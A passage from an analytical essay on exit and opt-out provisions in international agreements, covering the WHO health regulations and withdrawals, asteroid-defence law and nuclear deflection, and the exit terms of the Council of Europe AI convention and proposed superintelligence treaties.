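The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Argentina cited a legal, institutional and budgetary review, Israel referred only to "current circumstances", and Italy's letter gave no reason. Slovakia's government, which had already opposed the amendments in the Assembly, decided to reject them in March 2026, citing concerns about human rights and its constitution. New Zealand also rejected the amendments, and its foreign minister, Winston Peters, argued that decisions about New Zealanders' health should come "from Wellington, not Geneva", as Chris Lynch Media's *Government rejects WHO pandemic rule changes* reports.

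### The claim about lockdowns

WHO received the American rejection on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline, and the US government announced it the next day. The most serious charge is in a press release from the US health department, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), which claims that the amended regulations would let WHO "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit".

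During an emergency, the WHO director-general issues "temporary recommendations", which Article 1 of the International Health Regulations defines as "non-binding advice". Article 18 lists measures they may advise governments to take, including quarantine, compulsory vaccination and refusing entry to travellers. Article 3 affirms each state's sovereign right to make its own health laws. The 2024 amendments kept the recommendations non-binding and did not change this right.

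WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the organisation "has never had the power to mandate lockdowns" (Cullinan, 2025, *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on 'Inaccuracies'*). He was plainly correct about lockdowns, and he accepted that every member had the right to reject the amendments.

The formal joint statement by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, which HHS published the same day, is more careful and does not mention lockdowns. It objects to vague terms, "undue influence" on American policy, and a duty to adopt digital health documents. The last objection is also mistaken, since Article 35 lets states issue documents on paper or digitally.

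Their complaint about speech has more substance. The amendments oblige states to develop the capacity for "addressing misinformation and disinformation", but don't define either term. One government could meet this duty by publishing accurate information, while another might cite it to justify censorship. Gostin, who helped WHO draft the regulations, told Cullinan that they certainly don't affect American sovereignty. That goes too far, because any binding duty limits what a government may lawfully do. Switzerland shared the concern about speech, so it entered a reservation on that point and accepted the rest.

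### The case for deciding at home

Governments have better reasons than the lockdown claim for wanting to keep control. Under Article 22, a cabinet can bind its country to new rules by not rejecting them within ten months, even if its parliament has never seen the text. The United States accepted the 2005 regulations as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. Seven governments had to reject the 2024 amendments to give their parliaments time to consider them. Several of these governments openly supported the changes, so concern about this way of making law extends beyond WHO's opponents.

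WHO's regulatory power, which began with quarantine, has also expanded to cover access to medicines. Phelan and Gostin, who welcome this expansion, argue that the Assembly has now confirmed a broad reading of Article 21. A cautious government might reasonably ask how later officials will interpret a guiding principle such as "solidarity", especially since it cannot leave the regulations while it remains a member of WHO.

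Advice can constrain governments too. The WHO's director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected country disagrees, and voters cannot remove him. Opposition parties, courts and insurers may then treat his recommendations as the standard of responsible conduct, much as banks treat the Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering. Ministers have to explain any departure from his advice, but can blame the WHO if they follow it.

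Finally, lockdowns and school closures require governments to weigh lives, liberty and children's education against each other, and democracies disagree about how to do so. In 2020 nobody knew which policies would work best. Because countries chose differently, researchers could compare the results, and one mistaken rule could not harm everyone.

These are strong reasons for states to keep a right of rejection and to deny WHO the power to give orders, but weaker reasons to reject these particular amendments, which leave the main choices with governments. They also don't justify failing to report an outbreak. A state worried about later expansion can still reject the next amendment.

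### Leaving an organisation with no exit clause

WHO's constitution does not mention withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress therefore reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the country paid its dues for the current financial year in full. The Assembly accepted American membership on these terms.

Other states had no such arrangement. In 1949 and 1950, the Soviet Union and eight of its allies and constituent republics told WHO that they no longer considered themselves members. WHO replied that its constitution had no provision for leaving, and it treated them as inactive, so they did not have to apply again when they returned. Nobody settled whether they had had a right to leave.

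President Trump gave notice of American withdrawal from WHO in 2020, but President Biden revoked it in January 2021, before the one-year notice period ended. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. The notice was dated 22 January 2025, and the exit became official a year later, according to The Citizen's *WHO regrets US withdrawal, warns of global health risks* (2026). The American government said it was leaving because of WHO's handling of COVID-19, including delays in sharing information, and that it would work directly with other countries on disease surveillance.

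The United States left without paying about $260 million in dues for 2024 and 2025. On a strict reading, it had not met its own condition for leaving, so it was still a member. But WHO cannot make a government attend meetings or pay. Treating the United States as a member in arrears would do little except keep the debt on record and make a return simpler, as it did for the Soviet bloc. WHO referred the questions raised by the notice to its Executive Board and to the Assembly of May 2026.

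Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave as well. Its legal position is weaker because it reserved no right of withdrawal when it joined. It can argue that the nature of an international organisation implies a right to leave, as Waldock's list of treaties suggested. But it then has to explain why the United States thought it needed to reserve that right in 1948. The other members could settle the matter by consenting to Argentina's departure.

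### Whether a state that leaves WHO is still bound

The regulations don't specify what happens to a party that leaves WHO. One view is that its duties end with its membership, because the regulations bound it only through Article 22 of the WHO constitution, which applies to members. But some parties never joined WHO, and under Article 64 a non-member party may withdraw from the regulations on six months' notice.

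Phelan and Gostin regard this as the closest analogy for the United States, which would then stay a party to the regulations until it gave separate notice. This is the better reading, because Article 64 would make little sense if non-membership alone ended a state's duties. The American government appears to have taken the same view, since it warned in a press release that the amendments would become binding "regardless of the United States' withdrawal from the WHO". The United States and Argentina both still rejected the amendments after announcing that they would leave the organisation.

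If this is right, the United States still has to report dangerous outbreaks within the time limits of the 2005 regulations. It has given up its vote on future amendments, but any that it does not reject in time will still bind it. If it had stayed in WHO, it would have had more influence over the rules and the same right to reject them.

A state that properly left both WHO and the regulations would still have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to other countries. That duty probably includes warning them of a danger it knows about, as Albania should have warned ships about the mines in the Corfu Channel. But customary law sets no 24-hour deadline for reporting outbreaks and doesn't require an office that can be reached at all times. No court has decided how the duty applies to a new disease.

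### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members used the ordinary treaty procedure for their other response to COVID-19, the Pandemic Agreement. The Assembly adopted it in May 2025, after a committee had approved it by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States had already stopped negotiating. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, notes that, unlike the health regulations, the agreement binds only states that ratify it, because it was adopted under Article 19. Sixty states must ratify it before it takes effect.

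The agreement covers matters that the regulations hardly address, such as preventing diseases from passing from animals to people and spreading vaccine production to more countries. Its negotiators also answered the lockdown claim with a clause saying that nothing in the agreement may be read as giving WHO's officials authority over national laws or policies, including the power to ban travellers, require vaccination or impose lockdowns. This changes little legally, since WHO had no such authority before, but it gives governments a clause they can show to a suspicious parliament. A party may also leave on one year's notice once it has belonged for two years.

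The annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them is unfinished. Laboratories need samples and genetic sequences of a new germ to make tests and vaccines, but the health regulations require states to share only information about an outbreak. Indonesia exposed this gap around the start of 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, objecting that foreign companies used them to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

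Under the agreement, countries would share samples and sequences quickly. In return, manufacturers that join the system would aim to provide WHO with 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. The manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO, so a company could take part even if its own government stayed out. This could reduce the damage from the American absence if American companies see enough benefit in early access to samples.

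Governments had planned to finish the annex by the Assembly of May 2026, but in July they agreed they needed more time (WHO, 2026). Another round of talks ended on 18 September with the text still under negotiation (WHO, *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing*, 2026). The agreement cannot open for signature until the Assembly adopts the annex, so it does not yet bind anyone. In October the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness with three votes against (Cullinan, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, 2026), but such declarations are not binding either.

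### Reporting an outbreak

Although the political argument has been about lockdowns and vaccines, the firmest duties in the regulations concern information.

| Matter | What the regulations require | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak that may become an international emergency | Notice to WHO within 24 hours of assessing it | Nothing about whether to report |
| A WHO question about a rumoured outbreak | A first reply within 24 hours | Whether to accept WHO's offer of help |
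| Disease surveillance and laboratories | A minimum level of capacity | How to organise and pay for it |
| Lockdowns and school closures | Nothing | Whether, when and how |
| Vaccinating its own people | Nothing | Which vaccines to offer or require |
| Closing the border to travellers or goods | Scientific grounds, and notice to WHO within 48 hours if WHO has not recommended it | Whether to do it, within those limits |

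A government must report an outbreak if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

This division broadly follows the test for common threats, since outsiders cannot protect themselves from an outbreak that a government conceals. It is imperfect, because domestic policy can also harm outsiders: if a country lets a virus spread freely, new variants may emerge. But that harm is less certain than the harm from concealment, and preventing it would require far more control over how people live.

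States can fail to report outbreaks promptly even when they are obliged to. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of the city's health commission rather than from a formal notification by China. It asked the government for information on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January, although the regulations allow only 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the genome became public only on 11 January. Nobody knows how many lives a faster warning would have saved. China was already bound by every relevant rule, so abolishing the right to reject amendments would have made no difference.

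The regulations give WHO a limited ability to act when a government stays silent. It may use reports from journalists, doctors and other countries, but must first ask the government concerned to verify them. If that government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states. In September 2019 it announced that Tanzania had not provided details of suspected Ebola cases. Such announcements can embarrass a government, but WHO cannot enter the country to investigate and, as KFF notes, has no means of enforcing the rules.

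Honest governments also have reason to hesitate to report outbreaks. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the United States, the European Union and many others had restricted travel from southern Africa, against WHO's advice. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report. South Africa's laboratories had done what the regulations require, and its tourist industry lost much of its summer season.

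Phelan and Gostin describe a bargain at the centre of the 2005 regulations, in which states agreed to report quickly and other states promised not to impose needless restrictions on travel and trade. They think COVID-19 almost destroyed the second promise, which was always the weaker one. States must report within 24 hours, but a state that closes its border only has to give WHO its reasons and review the measure within three months. WHO may ask the state to reconsider, but the state can refuse.

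The 2024 amendments did little to change this. Phelan and Gostin suggest a binding and transparent process for deciding which restrictions are necessary. That would make reporting safer, but it would limit governments' control over their borders, which they guard at least as closely as their power to order lockdowns. A state could reject such an amendment within ten months and still expect prompt warnings from other states.

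## Asteroid defence, where there is little to opt out of

A government can seldom hide an asteroid the way it might hide an outbreak, because telescopes in many countries can see the same object. Governments share asteroid warnings and plan for deflection without any treaty on the subject. The main legal limits come from older treaties on space and nuclear tests, and a state might one day have to break or leave one of them to protect everyone.

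### Two bodies that cannot give orders

Two groups coordinate the work, both set up on the recommendation of a UN committee in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) brings together observatories, space institutions and independent astronomers. It had 81 members in October 2025, according to the *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). If an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth, the network notifies the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which informs every UN member.

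The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) has 20 members, mostly national space agencies, including those of the United States, China and Russia. It becomes active when an object wider than 50 metres passes the same 1 per cent threshold, and it can recommend a mission to governments. Its terms of reference (SMPAG, 2019) create no obligations. Each member pays for its own work and may leave at any time. The group decides almost everything by consensus, so one agency can block a recommendation. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023), in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*, expect that the others could then carry on informally without it.

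Leaving either group therefore does not release a member from any obligation. The other members would lose its telescopes or rockets, but in a best-effort problem like this the greater danger is that no country volunteers. Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin report in *Enabling planetary defense* that SMPAG acknowledges in its work plan that no country seems willing to take on the responsibility.

### Duties to warn and to act

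In 2020 a working group of lawyers from space agencies, governments and universities completed the main study of the law for SMPAG. Marboe and Haddaji (2021) list the group's members in *Planetary Defence*. In the summary it sent to the UN, SMPAG (2021) warns that the conclusions are the experts' own, and that several are tentative because states have hardly any practice in this field.

The study concluded that a state with information about a threatening asteroid should share it. It relied on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to report the results of their space activities as far as feasible and to show due regard for one another's interests. It also cited the "elementary considerations of humanity" that obliged Albania to warn ships about mines in the Corfu Channel.

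Johnson (2025), in *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*, doubts that any formal duty to warn exists. The treaty's reporting rule covers activities in outer space, which may leave out telescopes on the ground. Albania's duty concerned man-made mines in its own waters, and Johnson thinks it would be hard to extend that duty to a natural object in space. This is the more careful reading of the texts, but the possible exclusion of ground telescopes may matter little in practice. A state is most likely to be the only one that knows of an asteroid if it approaches from the direction of the Sun, where ground telescopes work poorly. A space telescope could find it, and the reporting rule plainly covers space telescopes.

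A state that gives a careful warning in good faith owes nothing under international law if the asteroid misses, even if other countries have spent heavily on preparations. According to the study, a claim might be possible only if a state releases false information deliberately or through gross negligence. A state that makes an honest mistake could still be sued in national courts.

The study found that a state has a right and a duty to try to protect its own population by deflecting an asteroid, within its means, but no duty to help other states in any particular way. As the law stands, a country with suitable rockets may therefore let an asteroid hit another country. Byers and colleagues suggest that a customary duty to rescue might apply, by analogy with the treaties on rescue at sea and in space. However, those treaties deal with people already in distress, so they are weak support for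 a duty to build and launch a spacecraft years in advance.

### The test of 2024 YR4

Astronomers using a telescope in Chile that the University of Hawaii runs for NASA first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. Three centres calculated its orbit separately, and once they agreed that the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent, IAWN issued its first notification, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). Later estimates come from SMPAG and from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

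| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in December 2032 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN, which informs all its members |
| 31 January | 1.3% | SMPAG meets online and finds it too early for immediate action |
| 5 February | 1.6% | SMPAG meets in Vienna and finds it premature to recommend missions |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations continue as the estimate peaks |
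| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps watching to confirm the fall |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues its final notice the next day |

An estimate can rise like this even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross Earth's path somewhere on a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, with every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is then 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 per cent. Once the line no longer touches Earth, the chance falls to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that the asteroid still had a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until James Webb Space Telescope observations ruled that out in February 2026.

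The warning procedure worked, but nobody had to make a hard decision. IAWN had expected the asteroid to fade from view in April 2025 and return only in June 2028. Before it faded, the chance of impact could have risen to "a couple tens of percent". Governments would then have had to decide whether to start building a spacecraft for an asteroid that would still probably miss. Waiting until 2028 would have left them four and a half years, and Johnson cites an estimate that planning and completing a deflection would take a decade or more.

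They had not settled who would build and pay for a mission, what level of risk would justify a launch, or which way to push the asteroid. For an object this small, evacuating the area might have been safer than a deflection that could go wrong. The places at risk lay along a line across northern South America, Africa and South Asia. Pakistan's space agency belonged to SMPAG and India's was an observer, but no African agency was a member.

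Much of this was still open when SMPAG met in October 2025. The group had only draft reports on what to do about a credible threat and on the consequences of a failed mission. It had made little progress on how to choose a deflection target, and was still collecting literature for its study of nuclear devices. Its lawyers were preparing a new report on the subjects they had covered in 2020. SMPAG also asked them about the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029, including whether one country could claim priority for its spacecraft over another's.

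### How a partial deflection moves the danger

The most efficient way to deflect an asteroid is to push it forwards or backwards along its orbit (Byers and Boley 2023, *Planetary Defence*). This changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, so it arrives early or late at the point where its path crosses Earth's. Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so a small change in timing can turn a hit into a miss.

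For a nearly circular orbit, the effect is easy to calculate. A push that raises the asteroid's speed by a small fraction *f* enlarges its orbit by about 2*f*. By Kepler's third law, under which the time for one circuit grows with the size of the orbit to the power 3/2, each circuit then takes about 3*f* longer. The asteroid therefore falls behind its old schedule by a distance of roughly

shift = 3 × change in speed × time before impact.

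Changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second ten years before a predicted impact shifts it by about 9,500 kilometres. With five years left, the same shift requires twice the change in speed.

Suppose an asteroid is due to hit Ruritania in ten years. Pushing it one way moves the predicted impact point east, across neighbouring Freedonia and then off the edge of the planet. Pushing it the other way moves the point west, across an ocean and then a third country. The figures below ignore Earth's gravity and the angle of approach, and measure the shift perpendicular to the asteroid's path rather than on the ground.

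| Direction | Shift needed to miss Earth | Push needed | Result if the mission delivers half the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 4,000 km | 4.2 mm per second | The asteroid hits Freedonia |
| West | 8,700 km | 9.2 mm per second | The asteroid falls in the ocean |

The eastward mission is easier, but if it only partly succeeds, the asteroid hits a country that was never in danger. Suppose the asteroid would kill 500,000 people in Ruritania, and the eastward mission has a 90 per cent chance of making it miss Earth and a 10 per cent chance of moving the impact to an equally crowded part of Freedonia. The mission cuts expected deaths from 500,000 to 50,000, but all the remaining risk falls on Freedonians.

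Byers and colleagues describe a similar choice in an exercise for a 2023 conference. The shorter route ran east over several countries in south-eastern Africa, including Mozambique. The westward route was more than twice as long and crossed the Atlantic, the south-central United States and north-western Mexico, but fewer people lived along it. If the United States chose the shorter route, it would put many Africans at risk to spare a smaller number of Americans and Mexicans.

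### Who may refuse, and who may act alone

Freedonia has good legal grounds to refuse. Imposing a deadly risk on another country's people without its consent is normally unlawful, and Byers and colleagues observe that states need not make sacrifices to achieve the best overall result for the world. Even if Freedonia's government agreed, its citizens might have human rights claims.

A state that went ahead anyway could plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But necessity does not cover an act that seriously impairs another state's essential interest, and Freedonia's survival is certainly one. The plea of distress looks more promising, because according to the 2020 study it is unavailable only where the act endangers more lives than it may save or creates a greater peril. But lawyers developed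 distress for cases such as a pilot who lands without permission to save the passengers, and applying it to a mission that a government has planned for years would extend it far beyond such cases.

The Security Council could override Freedonia's refusal with a binding resolution. Byers and colleagues have no doubt that the Council's powers extend to asteroids, since it has already used them in response to an earthquake. But only fifteen of the UN's 193 members would vote, and any permanent member could veto the resolution. The General Assembly could express a wider range of views, but it can only make recommendations.

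A state needs no permission for a mission that uses no nuclear explosive and puts nobody else at risk. The study found no special legal problem with ramming an asteroid, or with slow methods such as using a heavy spacecraft's gravity to tug on it. In 2022, NASA's DART mission showed that ramming can work when it changed the orbit of a small asteroid around a larger one. A state could therefore try these methods alone, and others would probably welcome it. They might respond to a risky mission with protests, sanctions or even a strike on the launch site, although any right to strike first in self-defence is contested.

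Freedonia can refuse but cannot stop the launch, because the state with the rocket decides whether to act. The law gives the most protection to the country with the least power over what happens. As with the unilateralist's curse, the government most confident in its own calculations may be the one that launches.

### Who pays if a deflection fails

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for any damage its space object causes on the Earth's surface, however careful it was. It must pay for damage in space, such as damage to another country's satellite, only if it was at fault. Marboe, Steinkogler and Soucek (2021), in *Legal Aspects of Planetary Defence*, explain that a launching state is one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for the launch. If several states qualify, an injured state can claim the full amount from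 any of them.

An asteroid is not a space object in this sense, because nobody launched it. If a spacecraft pushes it onto Freedonia, liability depends on whether the spacecraft "caused" the damage. According to the 2020 study, the push would ordinarily be enough for liability, and Marboe and colleagues also expect indirect causation to suffice. Johnson accepts that the law points towards absolute liability but finds it implausible that anyone would apply it so rigidly to a failed rescue. The Convention's drafters had falling rockets and satellites in mind, but they also wanted to protect victims who, like Freedonia, had no say in the launch.

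Canada made the only formal claim so far, after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite crashed there in 1978. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had asked for. The cost of a ruined city would be thousands of times greater. The Convention's claims commission can make binding awards only if both sides agree.

These rules discourage states from trying to deflect an asteroid. A state owes nothing if it does nothing or if its spacecraft misses, but if it moves the asteroid only partway, it may have to compensate Freedonia for a destroyed city. Ruritania might share that debt if it asked for the mission, since asking could count as procuring the launch. Kendal and colleagues therefore propose treating a mission that many states adopt together as a joint procurement, which would spread the cost among them, though they concede that current law is unlikely to support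 this.

Marboe and colleagues suggest that states agree on waivers of liability before a mission, with exceptions for negligence and a promise of compensation for victims. This could remove the fear of unlimited liability without leaving Freedonia to pay for Ruritania's rescue. The best time to agree is before anyone finds a dangerous asteroid, when no government knows whether it will be Ruritania, Freedonia or the state launching the mission. Once the line of possible impact points is known, each government has a reason to bargain for its own position.

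### When leaving a treaty might protect everyone

A state that leaves a climate or health treaty usually makes others less safe. But if an asteroid is too large or too close for other methods, leaving a treaty that restricts nuclear weapons could make others safer, because the treaty could prevent the only mission that would work, one using nuclear explosives.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the most direct obstacle. It forbids parties to carry out a nuclear test "or any other nuclear explosion" in space, and according to the 2020 study, this includes one meant to deflect an asteroid. Kendal and colleagues argue that the treaty need not apply far from Earth, because it was meant to keep radioactive fallout out of the human environment. They admit that this reading conflicts with the treaty's plain wording.

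The Outer Space Treaty forbids states from putting nuclear weapons in Earth orbit, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space. The study held that a nuclear device remains a weapon whatever its owner intends, so burying one in an asteroid would breach the treaty. Sending one straight to its target is less clearly a breach, and Byers and colleagues think that carrying a device on a spacecraft is not inherently illegal. The NPT also forbids a nuclear power from giving a device to a threatened country that has none.

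China and France never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so they have more freedom than the United States, Russia and Britain to use a nuclear device against an asteroid, though whether they could do so legally is still disputed. *Planetary Defense* (2019), a law article, examines five legal routes to a nuclear response.

| Route | Who must agree | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Nobody | The notice periods: three months for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, a year for the Outer Space Treaty |
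| Suspension by consent | The other parties | More than a hundred governments would have to answer in time |
| Self-defence | Nobody | An asteroid is not an armed attack |
| Security Council authorisation | Nine members, with no veto | A permanent member may refuse |
| Necessity | Nobody beforehand | The device must be the only way, and other states may dispute this afterwards |

Withdrawal is the simplest route if the state has enough warning. But the Partial Test Ban Treaty's supreme-interests clause fits a country saving itself much better than one saving another. Withdrawal also frees the state from more than it needs, because it could then test weapons in the atmosphere as well. And withdrawal may take effect too late. Astronomers discovered the comet NEOWISE, about 5 kilometres wide, on 27 March 2020, and it passed Earth harmlessly that July. A state that gave notice on the day of discovery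 would have left the Partial Test Ban Treaty only at the end of June, and the Outer Space Treaty the following spring.

A standing exception would allow nuclear deflection under stated conditions without any state having to leave a treaty. Supporters can argue that governments should settle those conditions calmly, before they know which countries are in danger. Johnson wants them to decide in advance only for the most extreme cases. An exception could require independent confirmation of the threat, proof that other methods would fail, and outside observers at the launch. A state that relies instead on the legal defence of necessity has to act first and find out later whether other states accept that defence.

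The main argument against a standing exception is that it would permit preparations as well as the explosion itself. A government could develop, test or deploy nuclear devices in the name of planetary defence, and nobody could be sure that it would use them only on asteroids. The exception would weaken the ban every year for a benefit the world might not need for centuries. Astronomers have found well over 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of the known ones is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years. Comets are harder to predict. Ramming and newer methods may also reduce the need for nuclear devices. Kendal and colleagues place some hope in projectiles that would break an asteroid into small pieces, although Lubin helped to devise that method and nobody has used it on a real asteroid.

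Kendal and colleagues warn that reopening the Outer Space Treaty to create an exception would let governments seek unrelated changes to it. Amending the Partial Test Ban Treaty would be more contained, and an amendment binds all parties once a majority ratify it. But that majority must include the United States, Russia and Britain, so each has a veto.

Byers and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed state facing destruction would care whether its rescue was illegal. If they are right, a standing exception would change little in the worst case and would mostly affect ordinary years, when its risks are greatest. Kendal and colleagues also mention a better option, in which governments agree on criteria now and the Security Council authorises a single mission if an asteroid meets them. This keeps the ban in force and gives states no pretext for a standing programme. A veto could still block the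 mission, and a state that acted anyway would have to plead necessity. That plea would be strongest if the asteroid threatened the whole world, because the mission would then protect every state's essential interests.

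## Exit clauses in AI agreements, adopted and proposed

Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to keep a ban in force without stopping a state from responding to an emergency, a problem that nuclear asteroid missions also raise. Governments have hardly had to solve it for AI so far, because the first binding international treaty on AI sets no limit on how capable AI may become, and it was still gathering ratifications in mid-2026. The strictest exit terms are in researchers' draft treaties, which no government has adopted.

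### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not expressly regulate AI's economic and market aspects, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

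A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international human rights law and respect the country's democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In most cases, therefore, the convention would not apply to a company training even the most powerful model in the world until the model was ready for use.

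Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) describes the national security clause as a blanket exemption, and notes that it covers national security activities no matter who carries them out. A private contractor working for an intelligence agency can therefore benefit from it. SecurityWeek objects that in tense times a government can call almost anything a matter of national security. A World Trade Organization panel could check whether Russia's emergency was real, but the AI convention has no court and leaves disputes to negotiation.

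The convention covers public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's main rules to them and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks they create. The party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time. A government that chooses other measures largely decides what they are, much as the Paris Agreement lets each party write its own climate plan. The European Commission (2025) attached a draft declaration on this point to its proposal that the EU ratify.

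The convention gives its parties so much freedom that they have little need to leave. A party may denounce it at any time without giving reasons. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month notice period, so notice received on 10 March takes effect on 1 July. Easy exit suits a treaty whose members gain no military or technical lead over one another by leaving.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In mid-June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for the convention to take effect for the EU.

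The United Nations has two AI bodies that need no exit clause because they impose no duties on states. The General Assembly created both in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report on AI's capabilities and risks. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting where governments and others discuss policy. A government can ignore the reports and stay away from the meetings without breaking any rule.

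### Drafts that disarm a state before it leaves

The draft treaties meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially better than people at all mental tasks) make leaving much harder. The drafters fear that such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, so they regard any state that leaves as a possible danger to the rest.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an early proposal, had ordinary exit terms. It would have banned AI systems that take more than 10^24 computing operations to train. Under a supreme-interests clause, a party could leave on six months' notice and keep all its chips, but had to state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The draft set no trade limits on states outside the treaty and would have taken effect after only two ratifications.

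Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and create an agency to monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

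The If Anyone Builds It draft also has a supreme-interests clause, but with twelve months' notice. The departing state must spend that period helping the agency certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards. It must move its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the agency approves, or disable them permanently. Unlike the NPT and Miotti's draft, the treaty does not require the state to describe the extraordinary events. If credible evidence later shows that the state is working towards superintelligence, treaty members may respond with "protective actions", which range from sabotage to military strikes.

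In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a fuller version of the book's draft. It keeps the exit article almost unchanged but puts different states in charge of it. The book's draft has a council of 15, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which decides most matters by majority. MIRI's version starts with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto.

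If Brazil left MIRI's agreement, the United States and China would have to approve where its chips went. If China left, it would need American approval, but it could also block the arrangements for its own disarmament, because the exit article does not suspend a departing member's veto before its exit takes effect.

The smaller council also affects states that want to reject a new rule. Under the book's draft, any party can block an amendment for everyone by rejecting it within 90 days, even if the council recommends it. Under the WHO's health regulations, a state that rejects an amendment exempts only itself. Under MIRI's version, an amendment takes effect once every council member agrees, and the other parties cannot block it or opt out of it. A third country that objects to a stricter rule can only leave the agreement, and it would lose its chips if it did.

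Scher and colleagues also propose rules to stop a state from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving. Their council may cap yearly chip production so that no party stockpiles enough chips for a quick start after withdrawal. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, need the council's unanimous approval, which depends partly on how likely the buyer is to withdraw. The rules for selling chips are looser, because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for much longer.

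Scher and colleagues list stricter options that they left out of their draft's exit article. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several parties kept renewing the chips' licences. Members could also keep important equipment in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement. Scher and colleagues say they chose "minimal deterrence methods", but elsewhere their draft permits remote switches that the council could use if it cannot verify compliance.

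### What a state loses by staying out

Both drafts reserve potentially dangerous AI hardware for members. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. They could sell them other advanced chips, such as those in phones, only with authorisation and tracking. Non-members could still rent remote access to monitored chips in member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too.

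Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them from states outside it, whereas climate treaties give members nothing comparable to withhold. Scher and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A state outside the treaty would have great difficulty replacing either supplier. The main exception is China, which already makes some notable AI chips, so the threat is much weaker if China is outside.

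The terms are harsher than those of the Montreal Protocol, which exempts non-parties that show they follow its rules. Neither AI draft has such a general exemption, but Scher and colleagues suggest an exemption for Taiwan, which cannot easily join a treaty with China. Taiwan could declare that it will follow the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for nuclear material.

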